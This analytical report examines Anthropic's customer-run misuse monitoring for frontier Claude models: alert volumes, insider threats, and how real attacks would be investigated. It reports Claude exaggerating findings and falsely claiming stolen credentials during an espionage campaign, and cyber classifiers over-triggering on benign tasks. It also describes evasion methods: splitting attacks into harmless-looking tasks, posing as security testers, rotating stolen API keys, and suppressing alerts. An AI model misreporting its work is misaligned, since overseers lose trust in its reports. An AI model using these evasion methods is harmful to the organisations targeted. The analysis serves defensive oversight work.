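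How often the safeguards trigger can vary widely between users. The same practitioner said that legitimate security prompts had triggered them significantly more often than average in his company's tests. Terms that defenders use every day, such as "CVE" (a catalogue entry for a publicly known vulnerability), frequently sent requests to Opus 4.8. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because a security team might trigger the safeguards in a large share of its sessions while a marketing department might never trigger them.

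Terminal-Bench results give an indirect measure of false alarms for Fable 5.1. The benchmark tests how well AI agents complete tasks through a computer's command line. In Anthropic's published results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1, and paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The gap probably understates how often the safeguards interfered, because Fable's score does not fall when a weaker model takes over and still completes the task. Suppose, hypothetically, that Mythos would solve 90% of the affected tasks and the weaker model 60%. A gap of 5.1 points would then mean that the safeguards had affected about 17% of all tasks. An agent's long tasks also give the classifiers more chances to trigger than a short chat does, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

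Anthropic said in June that it was working to reduce false positives, so the classifiers in Fable 5.2 may be more accurate than these figures suggest. Judging how well EFS works would require knowing what share of real attacks it flags, how long it takes to flag them, and how many alerts a typical company receives each month, rather than how accurate a classifier is on single requests.

A customer can count false alarms once its staff have investigated them, but it has no easy way to count the attacks the software missed. Anthropic or an independent tester could estimate the number of missed attacks by running simulated ones in a test account, mixed with ordinary traffic. The test would need to split attacks across sessions and accounts, since EFS is meant to detect attacks spread out in this way.

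EFS may also make it harder for Anthropic to improve its safeguards. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's stated reasons for the 30-day rule included catching new jailbreaks and reducing false positives. Because Anthropic does not train classifiers on EFS customers' data, it has fewer examples to learn from. If a classifier repeatedly mistakes a bank's normal work for an attack, Anthropic would have to learn of the mistake from the bank or find similar cases elsewhere.

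### Whether the software compares customers

The four accounts in the earlier example could belong to four different companies. An attacker might have stolen an API key from each and sent five requests through each key. To find the pattern, the software would have to compare data from all four customers.

Anthropic's September announcement does not say whether EFS does this. It promises monitoring "across time and accounts", which could refer to several accounts within one company or to accounts at different companies. The announcement uses the same wording to explain why Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule. Under that rule, Anthropic holds all its direct customers' data and could compare it fairly easily. Under EFS, it would have to combine data that each customer stores separately, possibly encrypted with the customer's own key.

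Customers have reasons to oppose such comparisons. A bank that wants to control its prompts may not want software to analyse them alongside a competitor's. An industry group quoted in the announcement said eight of its members had worked with Anthropic to define, among other things, "what automated review can and cannot see". The announcement does not describe the limits they agreed on.

Anthropic could look for some connections without combining conversations. For example, it could check whether alerts at two companies describe the same kind of attack, or whether the same internet address has used both companies' keys. If an investigation at one company confirmed an attack, Anthropic could search for similar activity at others. These methods would work best once the software had detected something suspicious at one or more of the companies, so they would help less if each company's share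 of the attack was too small to trigger an alert.

Connecting users is especially difficult when a company builds Claude into a product for its own customers. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, said in the announcement that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". If that means Anthropic's software cannot identify Cognition's users, it could not detect whether one of them also had an account elsewhere. Cognition would have to look for suspicious users within its own product.

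Evidence of an attack can also be split between cloud services. Amazon and Google run the monitoring on their own services, so if an attacker used stolen accounts on Bedrock, Google-managed Claude and the Claude Platform, Amazon, Google and Anthropic would each hold part of the evidence. Unless they shared their findings, none of them could see the whole attack, even if each compared all of its own customers.

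## What the customer receives and how it investigates

Suppose the bank in the earlier example receives a Safety Case about the engineer who was looking for flaws in its payment software. Most of her sessions over the past nine days concerned the bank's own code. But in the last two sessions, someone using her account asked how another company's login page handles failed passwords, then for a script to try thousands of passwords.

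### From alert to decision

The bank can retrieve the Safety Case from its cloud storage or through an API, and can pass it to its security information and event management system (SIEM), as Pogorelec reported. A SIEM collects alerts from a company's laptops, networks and email so that its security team can sort and compare them. If the SIEM also shows a login to the engineer's email from an unfamiliar country that morning, the alert about her Claude account looks much more serious.

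A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the bank can put it in the SIEM without spreading confidential text. Many employees may be able to search a SIEM, and an outside supplier may host it. But without the prompts and responses, an analyst cannot judge the case from the alert alone.

The analyst needs at least a reference to the right conversations, such as an account and a time range, and some indication of the suspected misuse. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor Pogorelec's article lists the fields in a Safety Case or mentions severity levels or deadlines for a response. Severity levels would help the analyst decide which cases are urgent, since a suspected stolen credential needs attention the same night, while an employee's odd questions about malware can probably wait until morning.

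The analyst opens the transcripts in the bank's own storage and looks for an explanation. The other company may be a supplier that has agreed to let the bank test its login page. The engineer may be doing something she shouldn't, or a thief may be using her account. The transcripts could look the same in each case, but her manager can probably say within minutes whether the bank had arranged a test.

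If the analyst suspects theft, records of the account's administration can help. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, the Compliance API gives Claude Platform customers records of events such as the creation of API keys and changes to account settings, but no conversation content. Anthropic keeps these records for six years, so the analyst can trace a key created long before the suspicious requests began.

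The bank might then revoke the key, suspend the engineer's account, reduce an AI agent's permissions or close the case as a false alarm. If the misuse was real, the analyst also has to work out what the thief obtained and whether anyone used it, because the model had already answered the requests when the alert arrived. The bank should also preserve the relevant transcripts before its normal deletion schedule removes them.

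Finally, the security team reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi.

### Whether the customer has to answer

The September announcement did not mention a report back. Anthropic wrote that alerts go directly to the customer and "their people take it from there". One customer quoted in the announcement welcomed control over what happens after an alert. Abdullahi's later account includes the report as a normal step, but does not make clear whether it is a contractual duty or a request that customers may ignore.

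How much of the investigation has moved to the customer depends on whether it must report its findings to Anthropic. If it must send a detailed report, the customer collects the facts but Anthropic can question its conclusions. If reporting is voluntary, the customer also makes the final decision, and Anthropic may know only that the software flagged something.

Some duty seems more likely, because Anthropic makes monitoring a condition of using Covered Models, and that condition would achieve little if a customer could leave every alert unopened. But this is an inference from the rule's purpose, so a company considering EFS should check its contract for an explicit answer.

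The report's contents are just as important. A one-word verdict, such as "harmless", would give Anthropic no way to check the customer's reasoning. Copies of the flagged conversations would let it check, but they would also give its staff the privileged documents or client data that the customer adopted EFS to protect. A workable report would probably state the cause, the accounts involved, the kind of help the model gave and what the customer did about it. For example, the bank could report, without revealing its code, that a thief had used an engineer's key for two sessions, that the model had written a password-guessing script, and that the bank had revoked the key the same day.

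A short factual report would still depend on the customer's honesty and competence. An honest analyst who mistakes an attack for harmless activity will report it as harmless.

If a customer doesn't answer, Anthropic can send reminders or restrict the customer's access to the model. It can't open the transcripts if the customer has chosen its own storage and switched off Anthropic Human Review. Restricting access would be a harsh response to one unanswered alert, because most alerts could well be false. But if there were no consequences, a careless company could ignore its alerts indefinitely. A sensible rule would set short deadlines for the most serious cases and look for repeated silence in the rest, which would again require severity levels.

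Anthropic has stated its powers more clearly for organisations it has approved for advanced security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lets security professionals use its models with fewer cyber safeguards, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under EFS, however, Anthropic's staff would have to rely on alerts and the customer's account of them, unless the customer handed over the conversations.

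On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's software raises the alert, so Anthropic might not know that a customer owes it an answer unless Amazon or the customer says so.

### How many alerts a company might receive

Anthropic's September announcement doesn't include alert volumes, so this example of what a customer's analysts could face uses invented numbers. Suppose the software monitors 10,000 users each day, and one in 100,000 misuses the model on a given day. Suppose also that the software catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users.

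There are 0.1 misusers on an average day (10,000 ÷ 100,000). The software catches an average of 0.09 a day, which makes one true alert about every 11 days. It also wrongly flags about ten ordinary users every day, so only about one alert in 112 is genuine, even though the software is right about 99.9% of ordinary users.

The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

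| Assumption | False alerts per day | True alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | One every 11 days | 0.9% |
| Software catches all misuse | 10 | One every 10 days | 1% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 1 | One every 11 days | 8% |
| Misuse is ten times as common | 10 | Nine every 10 days | 8% |

The share of an analyst's alerts that are genuine depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and barely on how much misuse the software catches. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.003% for an alert to have a 25% chance of being genuine, as it did in the earlier example of cross-request monitoring. Anthropic could get closer to that rate by raising alerts only when the evidence is very strong, but the software would then miss more attacks.

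If each false alert takes half an hour to investigate, the original numbers work out to about five hours a day, or 1,825 hours a year. That is roughly the work of one full-time analyst, which a large bank could afford.

Keeping the analyst attentive may be harder. Someone who closed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Over a year, the software would catch about 33 instances of misuse and miss about four. An analyst who dismissed one in five of the genuine alerts would miss about seven more, so the analyst's errors would let through more misuse than the software's. The system would then catch 72% of misuse, compared with 90% if the analyst dismissed no genuine alerts.

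The calculation treats each user on each day as a separate case. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster around particular developers, because work that triggers a false alarm one day is likely to trigger another the next. Clustering saves time, since an analyst who already knows the project can close the tenth alert in a minute. But an analyst who expects false alarms from a developer might also dismiss alerts caused by a thief using that developer's account.

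### Why authorised security testing adds false alarms

Companies hire people, often called a red team, to attack their systems with permission so they can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. These testers' requests can look the same as a criminal's, and the monitoring software may have no record that the target's owner agreed to the test.

Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic allows an organisation up to 75 users at the Red Team Access level, which covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. If the monitoring flagged one in five of them on a given day, the organisation would receive 15 alerts from its testers, more than the ten false alerts from everyone else in the example.

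Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked while it refines its safeguards. The warning is about the classifiers that screen requests immediately, but the software that produces Safety Cases also has to distinguish an authorised attack from a criminal one. Its false alarms take up the time of an analyst, who may work in a different department from the tester, instead of interrupting the tester immediately as a wrongly blocked request does.

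A company applying for Red Team Access with its own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. An analyst can check an alert against those approvals and focus on requests about systems nobody had approved for testing. Anthropic also recommends giving each access level its own workspace, role or cloud account, so the analyst can quickly see which alerts come from testers.

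Ignoring the testers' alerts altogether would be a mistake, because a thief would particularly want their accounts. Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring controls such as background checks and sign-in methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their credentials). But a tester can also exceed the limits of an approved test, deliberately or by accident.

Much of this extra work may not have reached customers yet. Anthropic requires data retention for organisations in the programme unless they have an exemption. It says eligible members will be able to keep the data in their own cloud once EFS is generally available. On Bedrock, Anthropic makes EFS a condition of taking part.

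### Who can staff the alert queue

In September, Help Net Security summarized the consequence for regulated firms as "the alert queue is now yours to staff." Many of the firms that helped design EFS had asked for this, but Help Net Security noted that they were a self-selected group of large buyers. The country's biggest banks have security departments that can take on another source of alerts, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of what a smaller company can manage.

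A smaller company, with 500 users and the same rates as before, would receive one false alert every two days and a true one about every 222 days. The workload would be light, but its analysts might go seven months without seeing a real case, and they would then have to recognise it after more than 100 false alerts.

Alerts also arrive at night and on weekends. An intruder who has stolen an employee's credentials has good reason to use them while the employee is asleep, and a company whose security team works office hours might not open the Safety Case until Monday. EFS cannot stop a weekend attack unless someone reads the alert or the company's own systems respond automatically. Automatic suspension would be fast, but with the original numbers it would lock out about ten innocent users a day.

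Some companies could pay another firm to investigate. Anthropic lists eSentire, a security company that monitors Claude usage around the clock and responds to threats on its customers' behalf. Its service uses activity records and conversation content from the Compliance API. A Claude Platform customer would have to supply the conversations another way, perhaps by giving the firm access to the customer's own storage.

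Hiring such a firm brings back an outside reader, which many customers wanted to avoid. But the customer chooses the firm and can limit what it reads. A bank might let the firm handle ordinary alerts and reserve conversations about client accounts for its own staff. A law firm whose sensitive documents could appear in almost any conversation would find it much harder to divide the work this way.

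### The customer and Anthropic as investigators

The Anthropic reviewers who examine flagged conversations under the 30-day rule know little about the company the conversations came from. In the bank engineer example, a reviewer could recognise a password-guessing script immediately and still not know whether the bank had permission to use it.

The bank's analyst can find out by looking up the engineer's project, asking the supplier about the test and seeing what else happened on the engineer's laptop. She can also check what an AI agent was permitted to do, which the conversation may not show. Her employer has already cleared her to read its confidential material.

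Anthropic's reviewers are likely to do better than a customer's analysts when a case is hard to judge because of the model's behaviour. They see attempted misuse from many organisations, so they may recognise a new jailbreak that looks like nonsense to a bank's analyst. They may also know which of the model's answers would give an attacker real help. A corporate analyst can easily mistake a textbook explanation for a dangerous secret, or overlook the detail that makes an attack work.

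Some customers lack the expertise to investigate an alert about biological weapons. A bank's security team has no reason to employ anyone who can assess a laboratory method, so the bank would need outside help even if it knew exactly who had sent the prompts. A drug company does employ such people, although they may not work in security.

The customer can probably investigate most alerts better than Anthropic can. If the great majority are false alarms, the main task is to find the innocent explanation, which is usually in the company's own records. Anthropic's experience is most valuable in the few cases that are both real and unusual. Those cases could cause the most harm, so customers need a way to get help with them.

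A company could leave Anthropic Human Review on, and then both its own investigators and Anthropic's could presumably examine a flagged conversation. A company that switches it off could still send Anthropic selected excerpts when its own staff could not resolve a case. But an analyst would first have to recognise that she could not resolve the case herself, and she might mistake a new kind of attack for a false alarm and close it.

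The industry group for large banks that worked on EFS said its members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic's announcement does not list those conditions. They could include a procedure for asking Anthropic's staff to examine an especially serious case, or they could only restrict who may open a conversation. It would be important for a bank without a biologist to know which before it received an alert about a suspected biological weapons case.

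## What known attacks show about separating detection from investigation

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates serious misuse of Claude, and its published cases show how much investigators can learn by reading an attacker's conversations. Under EFS, customers' staff do much of that reading, and Anthropic may learn what they find only if they report it.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the team's work into six steps. The table compares these steps with EFS for a customer that uses its own storage and has switched off Anthropic Human Review. The last column is an inference from how EFS works.

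| Step | What Anthropic's team does | Under EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds suspicious activity through software, enforcement staff, partners and public sources | Software still does this, but staff cannot search the conversations |
| Investigate | Reviews the activity to learn what the attacker did and how | Passes to the customer |
| Attribute | Works out who is responsible, where the evidence allows | Depends mostly on the report back |
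| Disrupt | Bans the accounts | The customer can cancel a key or suspend a user, and Anthropic can still cut off access |
| Strengthen | Improves classifiers, policies and product safeguards | Depends mostly on the report back |
| Share | Informs governments, partners and the public | Depends mostly on the report back |

EFS changes even detection somewhat, because some investigations start with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. If a tip concerned an EFS customer's account, Anthropic couldn't read the conversations to check it and would have to ask the customer to look.

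Attribution may suffer because customers have little reason to attempt it. Once a bank has cancelled a stolen key and checked its own systems, it gains little by finding out who the thief was. Anthropic has more reason to find out, since the same person may return through another account.

Sharing matters because banning an account stops only further use of Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a phone surveillance system in Mali that a consultant built with Claude. The finished system ran on other models on local computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

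### Three documented attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the other two attacks in the table, one by a Chinese-speaking group and one by a lone French-speaking hacktivist.

| | Espionage campaign | Attack on about 50 organisations | Hacktivist campaign |
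|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies | Companies in several industries and multiple government agencies | 42, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks |
| Known intrusions | A handful | At least three | At least 14 |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated, but "sustained" | One month |
| How Anthropic found it | Sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
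| Account used | Not stated | Not stated | Stolen API keys |
| Anthropic's response | Banned accounts, notified affected organisations, worked with authorities and improved classifiers | Banned accounts and added monitoring for related activity | Disrupted the activity and strengthened safeguards |

In the espionage campaign, the attackers' software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second. After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them.

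The transcripts from that campaign were an unreliable record of what had happened. According to Anthropic, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. An investigator therefore had to check which intrusions were real before warning anyone. A company's analyst who had never seen an AI-run attack could easily believe a false claim of success.

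The group that attacked about 50 organisations used a lead agent to divide work among many others. It saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions, so the agents could continue where they had stopped. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and learned that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, but some of the clues presumably came from the conversations.

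For both attacks, Anthropic says only that it banned accounts. This suggests that the attackers had opened or otherwise controlled the accounts, since Anthropic would be more likely to cancel a stolen key than to ban its owner. But this evidence is weak, and some of the accounts could have belonged to other people.

The hacktivist collected API keys that their owners had accidentally exposed. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software to Anthropic, and anyone who has it can send requests at the customer's expense. The hacktivist rotated among the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

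These attacks are an imperfect test of EFS. The cyberattacks in the September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the espionage campaign took place before the first Mythos-class model appeared. So neither the 30-day rule nor EFS applied to any of them. Anthropic also chose these cases as the most notable of the attacks it had caught, so they can't show how many it missed.

### What each arrangement would have revealed

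Legacy ZDR and EFS both require Anthropic's approval, so an attacker who opened an ordinary account would probably get neither. Anthropic's reviewers could still read that attacker's flagged conversations. If the first two groups used ordinary accounts, EFS would have made no difference to Anthropic's investigation.

EFS matters when attackers get into the account of a company that uses it. Attackers could also set up a front company and apply for EFS. If the company passed Anthropic's eligibility check, the attackers would receive its Safety Cases and learn what the software had detected. The eligibility check is therefore a security measure as well as an administrative one.

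Everything in the table below is inference about a hypothetical case in which each attacker used a Covered Model through the accounts of legitimate, eligible companies. It is also based on the assumption that EFS does not compare data from different customers, though Anthropic has not made clear whether it does.

| Attack | Legacy ZDR | 30-day retention | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic sees the unusual volume, classifier results and any flagged content it keeps | Anthropic's software can connect the tasks, and its reviewers can read what it flags | The software can connect the tasks, and the company's staff can read them |
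| Attack on about 50 organisations | Anthropic's classifiers may catch individual requests, but nobody has a full record | Anthropic can follow the attack across sessions and possibly across companies | Each company can follow the part that used its own account |
| Hacktivist campaign | Neither Anthropic nor the keys' owners have a record of most requests | Anthropic can look for the same attacker in several owners' traffic | Each owner receives alerts and a record of how the attacker used its key |

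Under legacy ZDR, Anthropic could still have seen signs of the espionage campaign, because it can notice an account sending several requests per second without storing any text. But a legitimate company's automated software can also send requests that fast, and investigators would have needed the text to tell the difference.

A company's own staff could have checked the attackers' cover story more easily than Anthropic's staff could. If the attackers had used a real security firm's account, someone at the firm could have looked up whether it had a contract with the target.

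Pogorelec cites the attack on about 50 organisations to illustrate why screening individual requests is not enough, but the case only partly supports that point. When an agent resumed work, it presumably loaded its saved notes, which would have put the target list and stolen credentials into a single request. A classifier would have had a fair chance of flagging that request. Cross-request monitoring would have helped most with the smaller tasks that the lead agent gave to other agents, which would have been harder to recognise.

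The hacktivist case shows the largest difference between Legacy ZDR and EFS. A thief with an API key can send requests directly to Anthropic from another computer. Those requests bypass the owner's software, so the owner's logs don't contain them. Under Legacy ZDR, Anthropic would not have stored them either, unless its systems flagged them. EFS presumably sends all of an account's monitored traffic to the owner's storage, including the thief's, so the owner would have a record of the attack.

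### Warning the owner of a stolen key

Another case in the September report shows how useful a direct warning could be. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks, during which they attacked other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic points out that a stolen key also helps hide the attacker, because the requests appear to come from the key's owner.

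Under EFS, the owner could receive a Safety Case as soon as the software detected the change in activity. The owner's staff would know whether anyone in the company was working on a French retailer's systems and could cancel the key within minutes. Under the 30-day default, Anthropic's reviewers might recognise the attack just as quickly but would have to find the right person at the company. Anthropic could presumably disable the key itself, but might hesitate to interrupt a bank's payment software over an unconfirmed alert.

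The warning could also reveal a larger break-in. In several of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the criminals took a company's AI keys from its software suppliers. An unexpected request to Claude might be the first sign that a supplier had lost much more than a key. The company can trace where it stored the key and which other credentials were kept there, which Anthropic cannot do from the conversations alone.

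However, EFS puts the evidence where an intruder may be able to reach it. In one of the September cases, an attacker used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. If the victim had kept its Sealed Safety Data there, the attacker could have read the alerts and deleted the record. Under the 30-day default on the Claude Platform, Anthropic would have held the evidence where the attacker could not delete it.

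A company can reduce this risk by keeping the data in a separate cloud account with its own administrators, using storage that prevents anyone from deleting a file before a set date, and copying each alert to its SIEM immediately. These are ordinary precautions for security logs, but they matter more under EFS because the company may hold the only copy of the conversations.

### Attacks that use several customers' keys

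A company can cancel only its own key, so if one owner had noticed the hacktivist and done so, the campaign could have continued with the remaining keys. That owner would have solved its own problem, possibly without learning that the attacker had other companies' keys.

Each key's owner might still have held a substantial part of the evidence. Requests usually repeat the earlier messages in a session, so an attacker who switches keys mid-session leaves a copy of those messages with the next key's owner. But an owner would not have seen sessions that used only other keys, and could not have known that the campaign had 42 targets.

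Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have read what the software flagged in several customers' traffic and recognized it as one campaign. Under EFS, even if the software found a link between companies, no one could read all the parts of the attack unless the companies shared their conversations.

The speed of the investigation also matters. In another September case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days, or seven or eight a day, using one successful method with small changes for each target. If the first company had taken a day to investigate an alert before reporting back to Anthropic, the attacker would have reached another seven or eight companies by the time it reported, and more while Anthropic prepared a warning.

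Those warnings also require the names of the targets. During the espionage campaign, Anthropic identified the affected organisations itself and notified them where appropriate. Under EFS, the company whose account the attacker used would have to find those names in its own storage and pass them on. It might delay while its lawyers considered whether the victims could hold it responsible for losing the key. If it reported only that a stolen key had been cancelled, it would close its own case without helping any of the victims.

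Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold evidence when a key is stolen than in most other cases. A thief who uses a law firm's key to attack a retailer is unlikely to put the firm's privileged documents into the prompts, because most of the text would concern the thief's own plans and victims. A company could agree in advance to send Anthropic the transcripts of any session it had confirmed was a thief's, after checking that they contained none of its own material. This would give Anthropic much of the evidence it would otherwise lose and keep the company's ordinary work private. It would not help if the thief had also used Claude to search the company's files.

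The same transcripts would help Anthropic improve its classifiers. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. A customer's brief report would provide much less material for this work than the transcripts.

Under EFS, Anthropic could still learn from attackers who use ordinary accounts, but it would lack examples of attacks through large companies' accounts. In those accounts, the monitoring has to separate a thief's requests from a great deal of legitimate technical work. Examples from ordinary accounts may be a poor substitute because they don't contain that mixture.

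### Companies that would not accept retention

These are losses only if Anthropic could otherwise have read the conversations. That was never likely for businesses that struggled to use the most capable models with sensitive information under the retention rule, a problem Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Their traffic would have had no cross-request monitoring whether they stayed with an older model under Legacy ZDR or received temporary ZDR on Fable.

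EFS improves detection compared with either of those. If a thief stole the company's key, software could connect the thief's requests, and the company would have a record to investigate. EFS may not provide a view across customers, but Legacy ZDR offered little of one either.

The comparison is less favourable for a company that would not otherwise have used Covered Models. Giving that company access to Fable creates a new opportunity for attackers to misuse the model through its account, but it also lets the company use Fable to find and repair its own vulnerabilities. Whether access improves security overall depends on how well the company protects its keys and responds to its alerts.

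EFS weakens oversight most clearly when a company that had accepted 30-day retention switches to it, so its overall effect depends on who adopts it. If EFS mainly attracts companies that had refused retention, Anthropic will monitor more traffic. But if it becomes the normal choice for large businesses, Anthropic will lose access to evidence it could otherwise have used.

Anthropic could limit that loss by using its eligibility check to offer EFS only to companies with a legal or contractual reason to refuse retention. But a company that simply prefers to control its own data could reasonably complain if a competitor received better terms.

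### When the provider's monitoring fails

The case for leaving investigation with Anthropic also depends on Anthropic doing it reliably. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a serious failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside contractors Anthropic pays to test and rate its models' answers.

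About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers received nothing to examine. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the suppliers that hired the contractors screened applicants inadequately, and that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one.

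Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from safety tests, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar faults exist.

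In a second failure on the same contractor platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, several weeks after the contractors first gained access. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes, which shows how quickly a provider can act when it controls the accounts.

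Both failures involved Anthropic's own contractors, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it monitors business customers. But they show that a provider can hold all the relevant data and still miss a problem for months. Having customers investigate would not fix this kind of fault, because under EFS they still depend on the provider's software to raise alerts.

A similar fault in EFS could be harder to investigate afterwards. Anthropic could check eleven months of contractor traffic because it still had the transcripts. An EFS customer may delete its data after about 30 days, so most of the record could be gone before anyone discovered the fault. Anthropic would also have to arrange a new search of each customer's storage, and each customer would have to read whatever the search flagged.

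But customers might discover such a fault sooner than Anthropic did. A large bank that normally receives several false alarms a day would notice if they suddenly stopped, while a small company that receives only a few alerts a year would probably assume nothing was wrong.

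## Accountability when a customer's own staff or agents misuse the model

A company has every reason to stop a thief using its stolen key, but its interests are less clear when the person misusing the model works for it. The company may be liable for what the employee did, the employee may be a senior manager, and under EFS the company's own staff decide what the evidence means. The three cases below assume a customer on the Claude Platform that keeps the data in its own storage and has switched off Anthropic Human Review.

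### An employee who attacks outsiders

Suppose a bank employee uses Fable through the bank's account to break into the systems of a company that recently fired his brother. The Safety Case goes to the bank's security team. The employee isn't on that team, so he can't close or hide the case. The team can read his conversations, check whether his job had anything to do with the other company, and suspend him the same day.

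Anthropic noted in September that enterprises have long monitored for insider risk and now want help monitoring agents. Employers can also discipline or dismiss staff, which Anthropic cannot. For the Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require the customer to tell users that it can access and control their data, so employees have little basis for claiming they weren't warned. Some countries require more than a warning. In Germany, a works council has a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour, so a company there might need an agreement with the council before its analysts could use Safety Cases against staff.

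EFS covers only the employer's account, so an employee could avoid it by signing in with a personal one. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers the coding tool Claude Code, warns that the employer's ZDR arrangement doesn't apply to sessions under a personal account. It also describes settings that force developers to sign in to the employer's organisation. In a personal session, Anthropic would hold the data and its own staff could investigate. A careful insider would therefore use the work account mainly for things a personal account couldn't provide, such as access to the employer's internal systems or Mythos.

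Few people outside the bank would learn of the attack. Anthropic can presumably see that its software created a Safety Case, and it receives whatever the bank reports back. In the United States, a business generally has no duty to tell the police or the victim that an employee has committed a crime. The bank could dismiss the employee and tell Anthropic that it had removed a user who broke the rules, without telling the company that was attacked.

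### A security administrator who controls the logs

Suppose the head of security monitoring at a software company with 300 employees uses the model to develop exploits that she sells privately. The alert about her arrives in her own queue. She can mark it as authorised testing and tell Anthropic the same, which is plausible because testing is part of her job.

She could also delete the conversations or, if she manages the company's encryption key, disable it. Either step would probably attract attention because it would disrupt monitoring for the whole company, but a false explanation would look like any other closed false alarm.

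According to Anthropic, its own reviewers under the 30-day default "cannot suppress or modify" the log of their access. Under EFS, the customer configures the audit log and so decides whether its own investigators face a similar control.

The company could send a copy of every alert to someone outside the security team, such as an internal auditor, and forbid staff from closing cases about their own accounts. It could also divide permissions among different people. According to Anthropic, setting up a customer-managed key on the Claude Platform requires the Organization Admin role in Claude, but the key stays in the company's cloud account, where a different person can control it. A large bank has enough staff for these measures, but a company with a two-person security team may not.

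If Anthropic's right to keep flagged sessions for two years extends to EFS, a copy kept by Anthropic would also stop a dishonest administrator from destroying every record of a session. A contract that barred Anthropic from keeping copies, in order to protect a law firm's documents, would let a dishonest administrator at that firm destroy the only copy.

Uber's handling of a 2016 data theft shows that a security chief can keep an incident quiet for a year. Hackers told the chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, that they had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security at the time. The public found out after a new chief executive had taken over, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing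 the investigation and concealing a crime. He had not stolen the data himself, and an administrator who had committed the crime would have even more reason to hide it.

### A company whose management approves the misuse

When managers approve the misuse, everyone who receives the alert works for them. A private intelligence firm that breaks into email accounts for its clients could tell Anthropic that the owners of those accounts had hired it to test their defences. Nobody at the firm would cut off its access to the model, so Anthropic or a cloud provider would have to.

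Managers may also approve an attack that they wrongly believe is legal. Suppose criminals steal a retailer's customer data, and the retailer uses Claude to break into the criminals' server and delete the data. The retailer's analyst would see the alert, confirm that the managers had approved the work and honestly report it as authorised. US law generally forbids such counterattacks, even by the victim of a theft. A reviewer at Anthropic might recognise the problem, because she would have no reason to treat the managers' approval as sufficient.

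Anthropic's eligibility check is the main barrier to a dishonest firm. If such a firm passes, Anthropic would have to notice a pattern in the alerts and the firm's explanations for them. An honest penetration-testing company would also receive many alerts and explain each one with a client's contract, so the pattern alone would prove little. But Anthropic could ask the supposed client whether it had ordered the test, which would expose a false explanation without anyone at Anthropic reading the conversations.

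Employees could report the firm too. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain whistleblowers at AI developers but not at their customers, whose staff would have to rely on more general laws.

The table compares the three cases. Its entries are inferences from how EFS works.

| | Employee attacks outsiders | Administrator misuses the model | Management approves the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
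| Who gets the alert | The security team | The administrator, and anyone else whom the company has arranged to notify | Staff who work for the managers |
| Who can suppress it | The security team or its superiors | The administrator | The managers |
| Who can cut off access | The company or Anthropic | The administrator's superiors or Anthropic | In practice, only Anthropic |
| Who outside would learn of it | Anthropic, from the report back | Possibly nobody | Anthropic, if it checks the explanations, or the authorities, if an employee speaks up |

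### Employers' reasons to act and to keep quiet

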